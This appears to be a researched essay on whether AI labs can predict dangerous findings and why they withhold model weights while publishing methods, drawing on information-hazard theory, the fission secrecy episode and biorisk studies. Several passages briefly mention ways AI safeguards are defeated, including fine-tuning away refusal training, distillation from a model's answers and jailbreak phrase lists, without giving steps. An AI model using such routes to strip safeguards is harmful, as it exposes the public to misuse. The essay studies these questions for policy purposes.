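# Predicting which AI research is dangerous, and withholding model weights while publishing methods

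## What can an AI lab publish, and what can it hold back?

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide how much of each system to share. They can publish a paper about it, sell access to it as an online service, let anyone download it, or keep everything to themselves. Since the late 2010s, several have withheld a trained model, saying it was too risky to share, but published a paper on how to make one. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, did this in 2019 with a text generator named GPT-2.

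Publishing a model's methods while withholding its weights looks odd, because a reader with enough computers, data and skill can use the methods to build a very similar model. Whether withholding the weights protects anyone then depends on who has those resources and what sort of harm one is worried about.

Some people in the field treat research papers as the harmless part of a release. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an interviewee in a technical role proposed releasing a system in stages: first research papers and the broad architecture, then access through a service, and finally the trained model. This order makes more sense for preventing immediate misuse by outsiders than for limiting what a rival lab could build later.

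### What training produces

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are the model's weights. To train the network, the developer feeds it an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output misses the target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

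Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with this file can run the model without the developer's help and train it a little further ("fine-tuning") to change how it behaves.

The method is the knowledge of how to build such a model. It includes the architecture (how the units connect), the training procedure, and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of the model and how far each adjustment moves the weights. It also includes the reasons these choices work. All of this fits in a paper, but readers can't get the weights from it without paying to train the model again.

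### The parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a complete release, down to log files and sample outputs. A coarser list of seven is enough for thinking about danger. The first six rows below are things a developer can hand over, ordered from least to most finished. The last row covers letting people use a model without handing over any of it.

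| What the developer releases | What a recipient can do with it | What the recipient still needs | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News that a result is possible | Pursue a goal that is known to be reachable | An approach, the details, computing power, data, skill | No |
| The idea | Skip the search for an approach | The details, computing power, data, skill | No |
| The full method, with hyperparameters | Train a comparable model | Computing power, data, engineers | No |
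| Code | Skip most of the programming | Computing power, data, any missing software libraries | Not once others have copied it |
| Training data | Skip collecting and cleaning it | The method, computing power | Not once others have copied it |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model, and strip out its safeguards | Hardware to run it, some skill | No |
| Use through a service | Get answers, within the provider's rules | An account and the fee | Yes, except for answers that users have saved |

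Developers rarely announce a finding without publishing the details. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose the algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of discovery. Readers still learn that the flaws are mathematical, that AI models can help find them, and that the newer US post-quantum standards do not share them, which narrows the search. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, described in detail attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production.

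An idea differs from a full method in its level of detail, and calling a publication a "paper" can obscure how much detail it gives. White and colleagues distinguish research papers, which set out the methodology, from technical reports, which describe a model's performance for users but don't include enough detail to reproduce it.

Publishing code and data saves other researchers work, up to a point. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that code is largely unrunnable when it depends on libraries that only one organisation has. According to White and colleagues, training data is the component that developers most often hold back. Storage is seldom the obstacle. The Pile, a public collection used in many later datasets and models, takes up 1,346 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

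Withholding a model's weights mainly shuts out people who could afford to run the model but not to train one, a group that doesn't include governments or large companies. Solaiman and colleagues worked out what it took in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download. A user needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, to run it in a compressed form, and about twelve to run it at its original precision with the longest inputs. That comes to $200,000 or $300,000 before the cost of servers, though users can rent the hardware instead. Smaller models are far cheaper to run, and some run on a personal computer. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so $200,000 is a thousandth of that or less.

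A developer who releases weights also cannot fully withdraw them later. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer cannot make others fix the copies they hold, and fine-tuning can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Withheld weights may still be stolen. The same report found no confirmed public case of this up to December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

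A developer can withhold a model's weights and still let people use the model through a controlled interface. This approach, called structured access, lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It also allows a staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which the developer first opens the service to trusted partners or the public, watches for dangerous features, and releases the weights only if it is confident that little systemic risk remains. However, anyone who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing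 model, but it does spread abilities that a developer meant to keep behind an interface.

Access to a model and knowledge of how it was made can vary independently, though discussions of openness often put both on one scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access to a system: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmable, downloadable and fully open. A lab may publish a thorough paper about a model that no outsider has ever used. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, often come without their training code or data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that the risks and benefits of downloadable models depend on the exact combination of parts that the developer releases.

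### True information as a hazard

The usual term for the danger in knowledge itself, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition does not include a judgement about whether to publish. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that the term refers to risks, not certain harms, and that information carrying such a risk can still be worth sharing if the benefits are larger.

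Three of Bostrom's types matter most for AI research:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea without the details. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that simply demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it successfully.
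- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at a potent possibility, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of options, and a pointer shortens the search.

Weights are a data hazard, and so is a method with every setting specified. The claim alone that a certain kind of network keeps improving as it grows would be an idea hazard, if it is a hazard at all. A press release that describes a model as too dangerous to release is an attention hazard. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. A lab that publicly announces it is withholding weights therefore keeps the file back but also draws attention to the result.

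### Misuse and acceleration

People who agree that a paper is hazardous may have different harms in mind. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a model or a finding to do deliberate harm, for instance to write malware or plan an attack. Acceleration risk is the risk that a finding brings powerful AI sooner, before anyone knows how to make it safe. This can happen even if everyone who reads the paper means well.

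Bostrom's 2011 paper describes a military version of the second worry. Suppose a country leads in weapons technology but cannot keep its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its enemy. If it invents faster, its lead stays the same and both countries get more advanced weapons sooner, perhaps making wars more destructive. Bostrom later applied this idea to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, arguing that openness could worsen a race in which competitors take greater risks to be first.

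The two worries can rank the same papers in opposite order. Imagine a paper that shows how to train a model at half the usual computing cost. It contains nothing that a fraudster could use this week, so a reader who fears misuse may wave it through, while one who fears acceleration may think it among the worst things to publish. A list of phrases that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards gets the reverse treatment. (It may also help whoever has to repair the safeguards; *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines when publication favours one side or the other.)

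Publishing the method while withholding the weights can therefore protect against misuse, as long as nobody who would misuse the model or share its weights repeats the training. It does very little to prevent faster AI development, because the labs that could speed it up are the ones that can use the published method.

Keeping a model entirely in-house has a similar limit, because the model can still go wrong inside the company and can still help its owner with AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's November article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on a debate at the two companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally.

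### Reasons to share and reasons not to

The first scientific argument for openness is that researchers need to be able to check each other's results. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list the problems that arise when researchers can use a model only through a company's service. The provider may change the model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The provider may also retire a model, as OpenAI did with both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so that nobody can repeat the experiment. Hidden instructions and filters around the model make it hard to tell which component caused a result. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers can use a closed model to prove that a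 behaviour can occur, but not to study the mechanisms inside the model.

Openness also spreads the benefits of AI. Outsiders can adapt downloadable weights to languages with few speakers or to legal and medical work, and can run them on their own machines to keep sensitive data private. More people can also look for flaws, though they may not find them.

Most of these advantages come from the weights. A university group that has only the method for a very large model cannot afford to check it by training its own. For models of that size, publishing the paper but withholding the weights helps well-funded rivals most and independent scientists least, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about rivals would want. Papers are still valuable without the weights, however. White and colleagues credit open access to research with many improvements to the transformer, the architecture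 behind today's language models.

AI labs hold back information partly for commercial reasons, which Bostrom's definition does not exclude. One of his types is the intellectual property hazard, the risk to one firm that another will obtain its know-how. Michaelov and colleagues attribute the growing scarcity of information about commercial models to the wish to preserve a competitive advantage. Firms can also use safety arguments to protect that advantage. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that some leading firms have presented stricter licensing as responsible gatekeeping. Safety and commercial motives also mix in current decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyberattack abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discussed the announcement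 alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, for which they had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that they were cautious.

An outsider can seldom tell from the act alone whether a company withholds model weights to protect the public or to protect its lead. A company that feared only its competitors would hide its methods first, so one that publishes its methods and withholds the weights probably has some other concern as well. This evidence is weak, because companies can earn money by renting out the use of their weights, and they also have selfish reasons to publish research. Bostrom mentions, for example, that doing original research in the open builds the skill a company needs to keep up with research done elsewhere.

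## Why is it hard to foresee which AI findings will be dangerous?

A lab that wants to hold back its dangerous findings has to recognise them before it publishes. At that stage its staff can study the result, but not how other people will use it. Several problems make this hard, and a more careful reviewer would overcome only some of them.

### Sources of uncertainty

The dangers of a general finding are hard to foresee because it can be used for many purposes. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper mostly by Google researchers, introduced the transformer to improve machine translation, and its main results are for English to German and English to French. Developers have since used the same architecture to build chatbots, coding assistants and protein models. Someone reviewing the paper for misuse in 2017 would probably have considered how translation could be misused, found little risk,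 and cleared it.

Other findings do no harm until something else, such as better hardware or more data, becomes available. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to read handwritten postcodes. Such networks remained a specialised tool for about two decades. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger one on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Their program misclassified 15% of the test pictures in a well-known contest, against 26% for the runner-up. Governments now use descendants of these networks to pick out faces in crowds. The main idea was more than twenty years old by 2012, but graphics cards had since become cheap and a large set of labelled photographs had become available.

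Some abilities appear only in larger models. When OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in eight sizes in 2020, the second-largest version got two-digit addition right about half the time and the largest got it right every time. Nobody had set out to teach either one to add. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score on whole answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A developer who tracked single digits would have seen steady progress and could have predicted the jump. But developers can only make such predictions about abilities that somebody has thought of measuring.

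Most ideas that look powerful don't last, which makes the few important ones hard to pick out in advance. In 2021 Sharan Narang, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google re-tested many published modifications of the transformer in a shared codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. A reviewer who had flagged every promising gain in efficiency would mostly have flagged ideas that turned out not to matter.

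The harm also depends on what other people already know, which rivals don't usually announce. In 1940 American physicists kept secret a measurement of how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, because it bore on whether anyone could build a nuclear reactor. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value in a December 1939 report to the German army, as Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) show in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, but the Americans had no way of knowing that.

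Finally, investigating a hazard can create it. Bostrom observes that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described how this happened to them while they were preparing a talk on the misuse of AI in drug design. Their company's software normally avoided toxic molecules, and they reversed that setting to see what would happen. In under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. Their warning may well have been worth giving, but it also showed readers that the method works.

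### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe. In a 2018 post explaining why MIRI would keep most new results private by default, Nate Soares, then its executive director, considered whether that theory might also help people build more powerful AI. He used two analogies for how things could turn out.

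One example is interval arithmetic, which deals with the small rounding errors that can build up as computers calculate. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound that are certain to contain the true value. For the square root of a number between 2 and 2.1, it gives bounds of 1.414 and 1.450. The user then knows how large the error could be, but the program has to do more work because it tracks two numbers instead of one. Discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If insights about AI safety are like this, Soares wrote, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

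The other analogy is probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still shape how researchers think about their algorithms, although probability theory cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build software that does so without thinking much about probability. If safety insights are like probability theory, it is much less clear that publishing them does good.

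Probability theory and interval arithmetic can look alike when they are first discovered. Both are mathematics for handling quantities that one doesn't know exactly, and neither is dangerous by itself. When Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat laid the basis of probability theory in their letters of 1654, they were working out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game of chance. Probability theory differs from interval arithmetic because of the work other people later did with it, so a reviewer cannot find the difference by reading the original result more closely.

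Soares concluded that releases call for caution and possibly very long delays, because it is hard to know what ideas may follow five or ten years after an insight. He also saw less reason to worry if current methods are already close to producing AI as capable as people, because new theory would then have little time to influence those methods and would mainly affect their safety. The argument for delay therefore gets weaker as AI advances. It also doesn't establish how common each kind of insight is. If one safety result in three resembles probability theory, a long delay looks sensible, but if only one in a thousand does, the delay mostly holds up useful work.

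### A thousand papers

The results of screening papers depend heavily on how common dangerous findings are, even if the screening is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers write 1,000 papers, of which 5 are hazardous. A reviewer catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

On average, the reviewer flags 4.5 of the 5 hazardous papers and 99.5 of the 995 harmless ones, which is 10%. Of the about 104 flagged papers, 4 or 5 are hazardous, so roughly 22 of every 23 authors who receive a warning have written something harmless.

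The same reviewer looks much better or much worse when the share of hazardous papers (the base rate) changes:

| Hazardous papers per 1,000 | Hazardous papers flagged | Harmless papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |

If *b* is the base rate of hazardous papers, *c* the share of hazardous papers that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of harmless papers that the reviewer wrongly flags, the share of flagged papers that are hazardous is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, wrongly flagged harmless papers make up most of the denominator. With 5 hazardous papers in 1,000, catching all of them would raise the share only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of harmless papers would raise it to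 31%.

Whether 104 flags are too many depends on what happens to the flagged papers. If a second person reads each one, the extra burden is small. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would narrow them to about 14 papers, of which 4 would be hazardous. That assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if they have the same training. If the lab instead bars all flagged papers from publication, it suppresses about 22 harmless papers for each hazardous one.

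The example also makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that each paper is either hazardous or not on the day of review, though a paper can become hazardous years later. The second is that the reviewer catches 90% of hazards, which would need to be checked against measured forecasting records. However, a lab can raise the base rate of hazardous papers in its reviews by screening only areas where it expects trouble, such as work on pathogens or software attacks.

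### When the mechanism is known

People can foresee danger quite well when they know the specific mechanism that would cause the harm. Reviewers don't need to forecast when a paper contains a working attack on a cipher that banks use, or shows how to strip the safeguards from a particular model. They can follow the steps from the paper to the harm and check whether any are missing.

Nuclear fission is a good test of this, because many of the same physicists judged the danger before and after they knew the mechanism.

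In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". Colleagues in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target, so the machine used far more energy than it produced.

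Other physicists shared Rutherford's doubts about atomic energy, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens recount in *Nuclear Fission* (1986). In December 1934, a newspaper headline reported that Albert Einstein had "spiked" the hope of it. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The chemist Frederick Soddy had warned in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives, possibly waiting for a detonator, but he couldn't say what the detonator would be. In forty years of experiments, physicists had seen nothing larger than an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, leave a nucleus. Useful amounts of energy required much larger pieces to break off, which nobody expected.

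The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, came closer. In 1933 he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could trigger two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 such doublings the reaction would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea and had the British government keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

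The leading British physicists thought Szilard's scheme unworkable. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, says they were right about the reactions Szilard had in mind. The historian Alex Wellerstein made a similar point in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014). The patent assumed a type of reaction nobody had observed and relied partly on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons stuck together. Szilard wanted to fire neutrons at many materials to see what happened, but he planned to start with iridium, about 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea would work.

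Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934. They were splitting uranium atoms without realising it, and mistook some of the fragments for new elements heavier than uranium. Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* argues that the Second World War would almost certainly have taken a different form if someone had recognised fission even two years earlier.

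Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the decisive evidence in Berlin in December 1938, when they detected barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. Physicists quickly saw that this might make a bomb possible. By one account Fermi, now at Columbia University in New York, estimated the size of the hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan.

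When Leo Szilard raised the need for secrecy in January 1939, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. A better forecast would not have settled the argument, because Fermi and Rabi were already discussing the same 10% figure.

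### The attempt to stop publication

In early 1939, physicists did not know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Only Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and Fermi and Szilard's circle at Columbia were measuring this. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

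The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal delay the papers. When the group learned of the French paper, Fermi argued that they had no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, the figure that mattered.

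At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf sent the French a proper proposal. Physicists would submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until publication was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists agreed, and Szilard's group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr also went along, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

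Joliot refused. According to Weart, the French group had several reasons. They believed in open science, feared that others would publish first, and needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the pact was the private project of two refugees. They had also seen American press reports suggesting that the news was already out, but those reports were about a different, harmless effect. And they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one. They were right about the bomb physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare form, uranium-235, or making plutonium. So in April 1939 even the best-informed people understood only part of how a bomb could be made.

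The French published their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Its effect in Germany may have been smaller. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, write that the head of army weapons research had his staff collect everything on fission after Joliot's March result. They date the first official German meeting on uranium to 24 April, only two days after the second French paper, and the letter that led to the meeting was written earlier still. The French had already published the March result before they received Weisskopf's proposal, so the German army might still have become involved even if Joliot had agreed to the proposal in April.

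In 1940 American physicists managed to keep some fission research secret without any government order. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, uranium-238. Turner predicted that uranium-238 would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element that could undergo fission, now called plutonium. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that route. They had not connected their work with fission. Anyone who knew Turner's argument could see why their letter mattered, but it was still unpublished.

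Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the letter. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the United States had a secret programme.

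### The graphite measurement

The most famous paper that physicists withheld was about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The realistic choices were carbon and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make carbon look promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked for secrecy.

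In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got 7.5 millibarns. Another German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Because the measurement had a margin of error of 1 millibarn, the true value could have been above that limit. Bothe judged carbon unsuitable, and the German project pursued heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

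Park and colleagues reexamined the German reports and concluded instead that the German graphite was worse than the American, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Both sides had relied on the same faulty value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated their absorption figures by about 20%. Fermi's low result probably came from further errors in the experiment, since the commercial graphite he used should have absorbed more. The corrected absorption figures are 7.7 millibarns for the German graphite and 4.1 for the graphite the Americans finally used in their first reactor, compared with about 3.2 for pure carbon.

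Bothe had looked for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but he did not expect some of the boron to escape during burning. An American graphite expert, Herbert MacPherson, made the same mistake at almost the same time, although Szilard had suggested the correct explanation to him. Agreement between experts would have been weak evidence that they were right, as it would be for two reviewers of the same paper who share a blind spot.

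The strongest evidence against Weart's view is that the Germans soon learned what had gone wrong but did not change course. Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army mentioned the impurity but still rejected carbon, because German industry could not produce anything purer in quantity. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and the steel industry needed what there was. American physicists were lucky to find an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Even so, Fermi's figure could have reached Germany in mid-1940, well before Hanle's report and when the army was more patient, so one can't rule out that it would have prompted an earlier search for better graphite.

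Few people would have been available for such a search. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the whole German project employed fewer than 100 people and cost about two million dollars, a thousandth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. They also argue, more speculatively, that the German scientists avoided making progress because they did not want politicians to take an interest in a bomb. Pegram knew nothing of German coke supplies or budgets when he asked Fermi to keep quiet, and he had no reason to suspect that the number itself rested on errors.

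## How well have forecasts and tests spotted danger?

The screening example above assumed a reviewer who catches 90% of hazardous papers. In 2020 a leading AI conference ran something close to a real trial of such judgement, with authors reviewing their own papers.

### Researchers judging their own papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper that year to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms and benefits. It gave authors little guidance, and let them write that a statement was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or so general that they foresaw no particular application. It also told them it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

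Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the GPT-3 paper from OpenAI, which had forecast misuse of GPT-2 the year before. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those subjects. Few others put in that much effort. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

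The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. The difference is understandable because the rules invited theorists to opt out, but opting out excuses authors from thinking about the kind of work whose effects are hardest to foresee. An author's failure to think of an application is very weak evidence that the work is safe.

Authors also tended to emphasise benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely and found the same tendency. Some authors left out harms, and one team wrote that its work had no negative effects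 on society.

Efficiency was the most common type of impact, mentioned in 90 of the 300 statements. Bias came up in 72, privacy in 58, jobs in 19, and effects on the media, mostly misinformation, in 18. Authors usually presented efficiency as a benefit, sometimes because it saves energy or money and sometimes without giving a reason. Yet someone who worries about faster AI progress would look first at a paper that makes training cheaper. Nanayakkara and colleagues list eleven types of impact, and the faster arrival of powerful AI is not among them.

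In 27 statements, authors argued that their work was theoretical and so had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Others argued that they had only improved on something that already existed. One team wrote that its contribution was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". Such a claim can be true of each paper in a series even when the papers together make misuse much easier.

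Neither study could check whether the predicted harms occurred, because both appeared within a year of the conference. The statements are hard to score even now, since authors did not have to give dates or probabilities. They are better evidence of what researchers had in mind in 2020, mostly problems the field already discussed.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist that includes a question about whether the authors discussed possible negative effects on society. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, reported in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that some researchers felt responsible for the effects of their work but ill-equipped to do anything about them. It recommended that conferences set up a separate process to review papers for risk, and noted that these reviews would need better access to people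 able to assess the consequences.

### Experts predicting what models will do

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

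The participants also forecast when AI would reach that level, and most expected it after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most forecasts were therefore more than five years too late, for an event the participants thought would multiply the risk by five.

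The risk figures themselves are much harder to check. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% under the first figure and 98.5% under the second, so a year without one would barely help show which figure was more accurate.

The survey also covered withholding weights. In a scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep the weights of leading models private and guard against tricks that bypass safeguards, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate is for all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the experts thought withholding weights would contribute.

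### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that does well on a written test may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

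The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and to the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. Growing cells succeeded for 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just missed significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks after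 the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

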